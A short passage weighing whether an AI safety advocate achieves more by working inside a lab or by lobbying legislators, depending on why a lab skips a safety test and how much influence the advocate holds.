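Whether it is better to work from within or to lobby depends on what is blocking a particular safety measure and on how much influence the advocate has inside the lab. If a lab skips a test because managers think it is pointless, a respected colleague may be able to change their minds, while a legislator may never hear of it. If the lab skips the test because a rival would launch first, the colleague could convince everyone there that it matters and the lab still might not run it. A senior researcher whom executives consult would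 give up much more influence by moving to Washington than a new graduate would, and the graduate might be the only person a congressman meets that month who can explain what the test is for.
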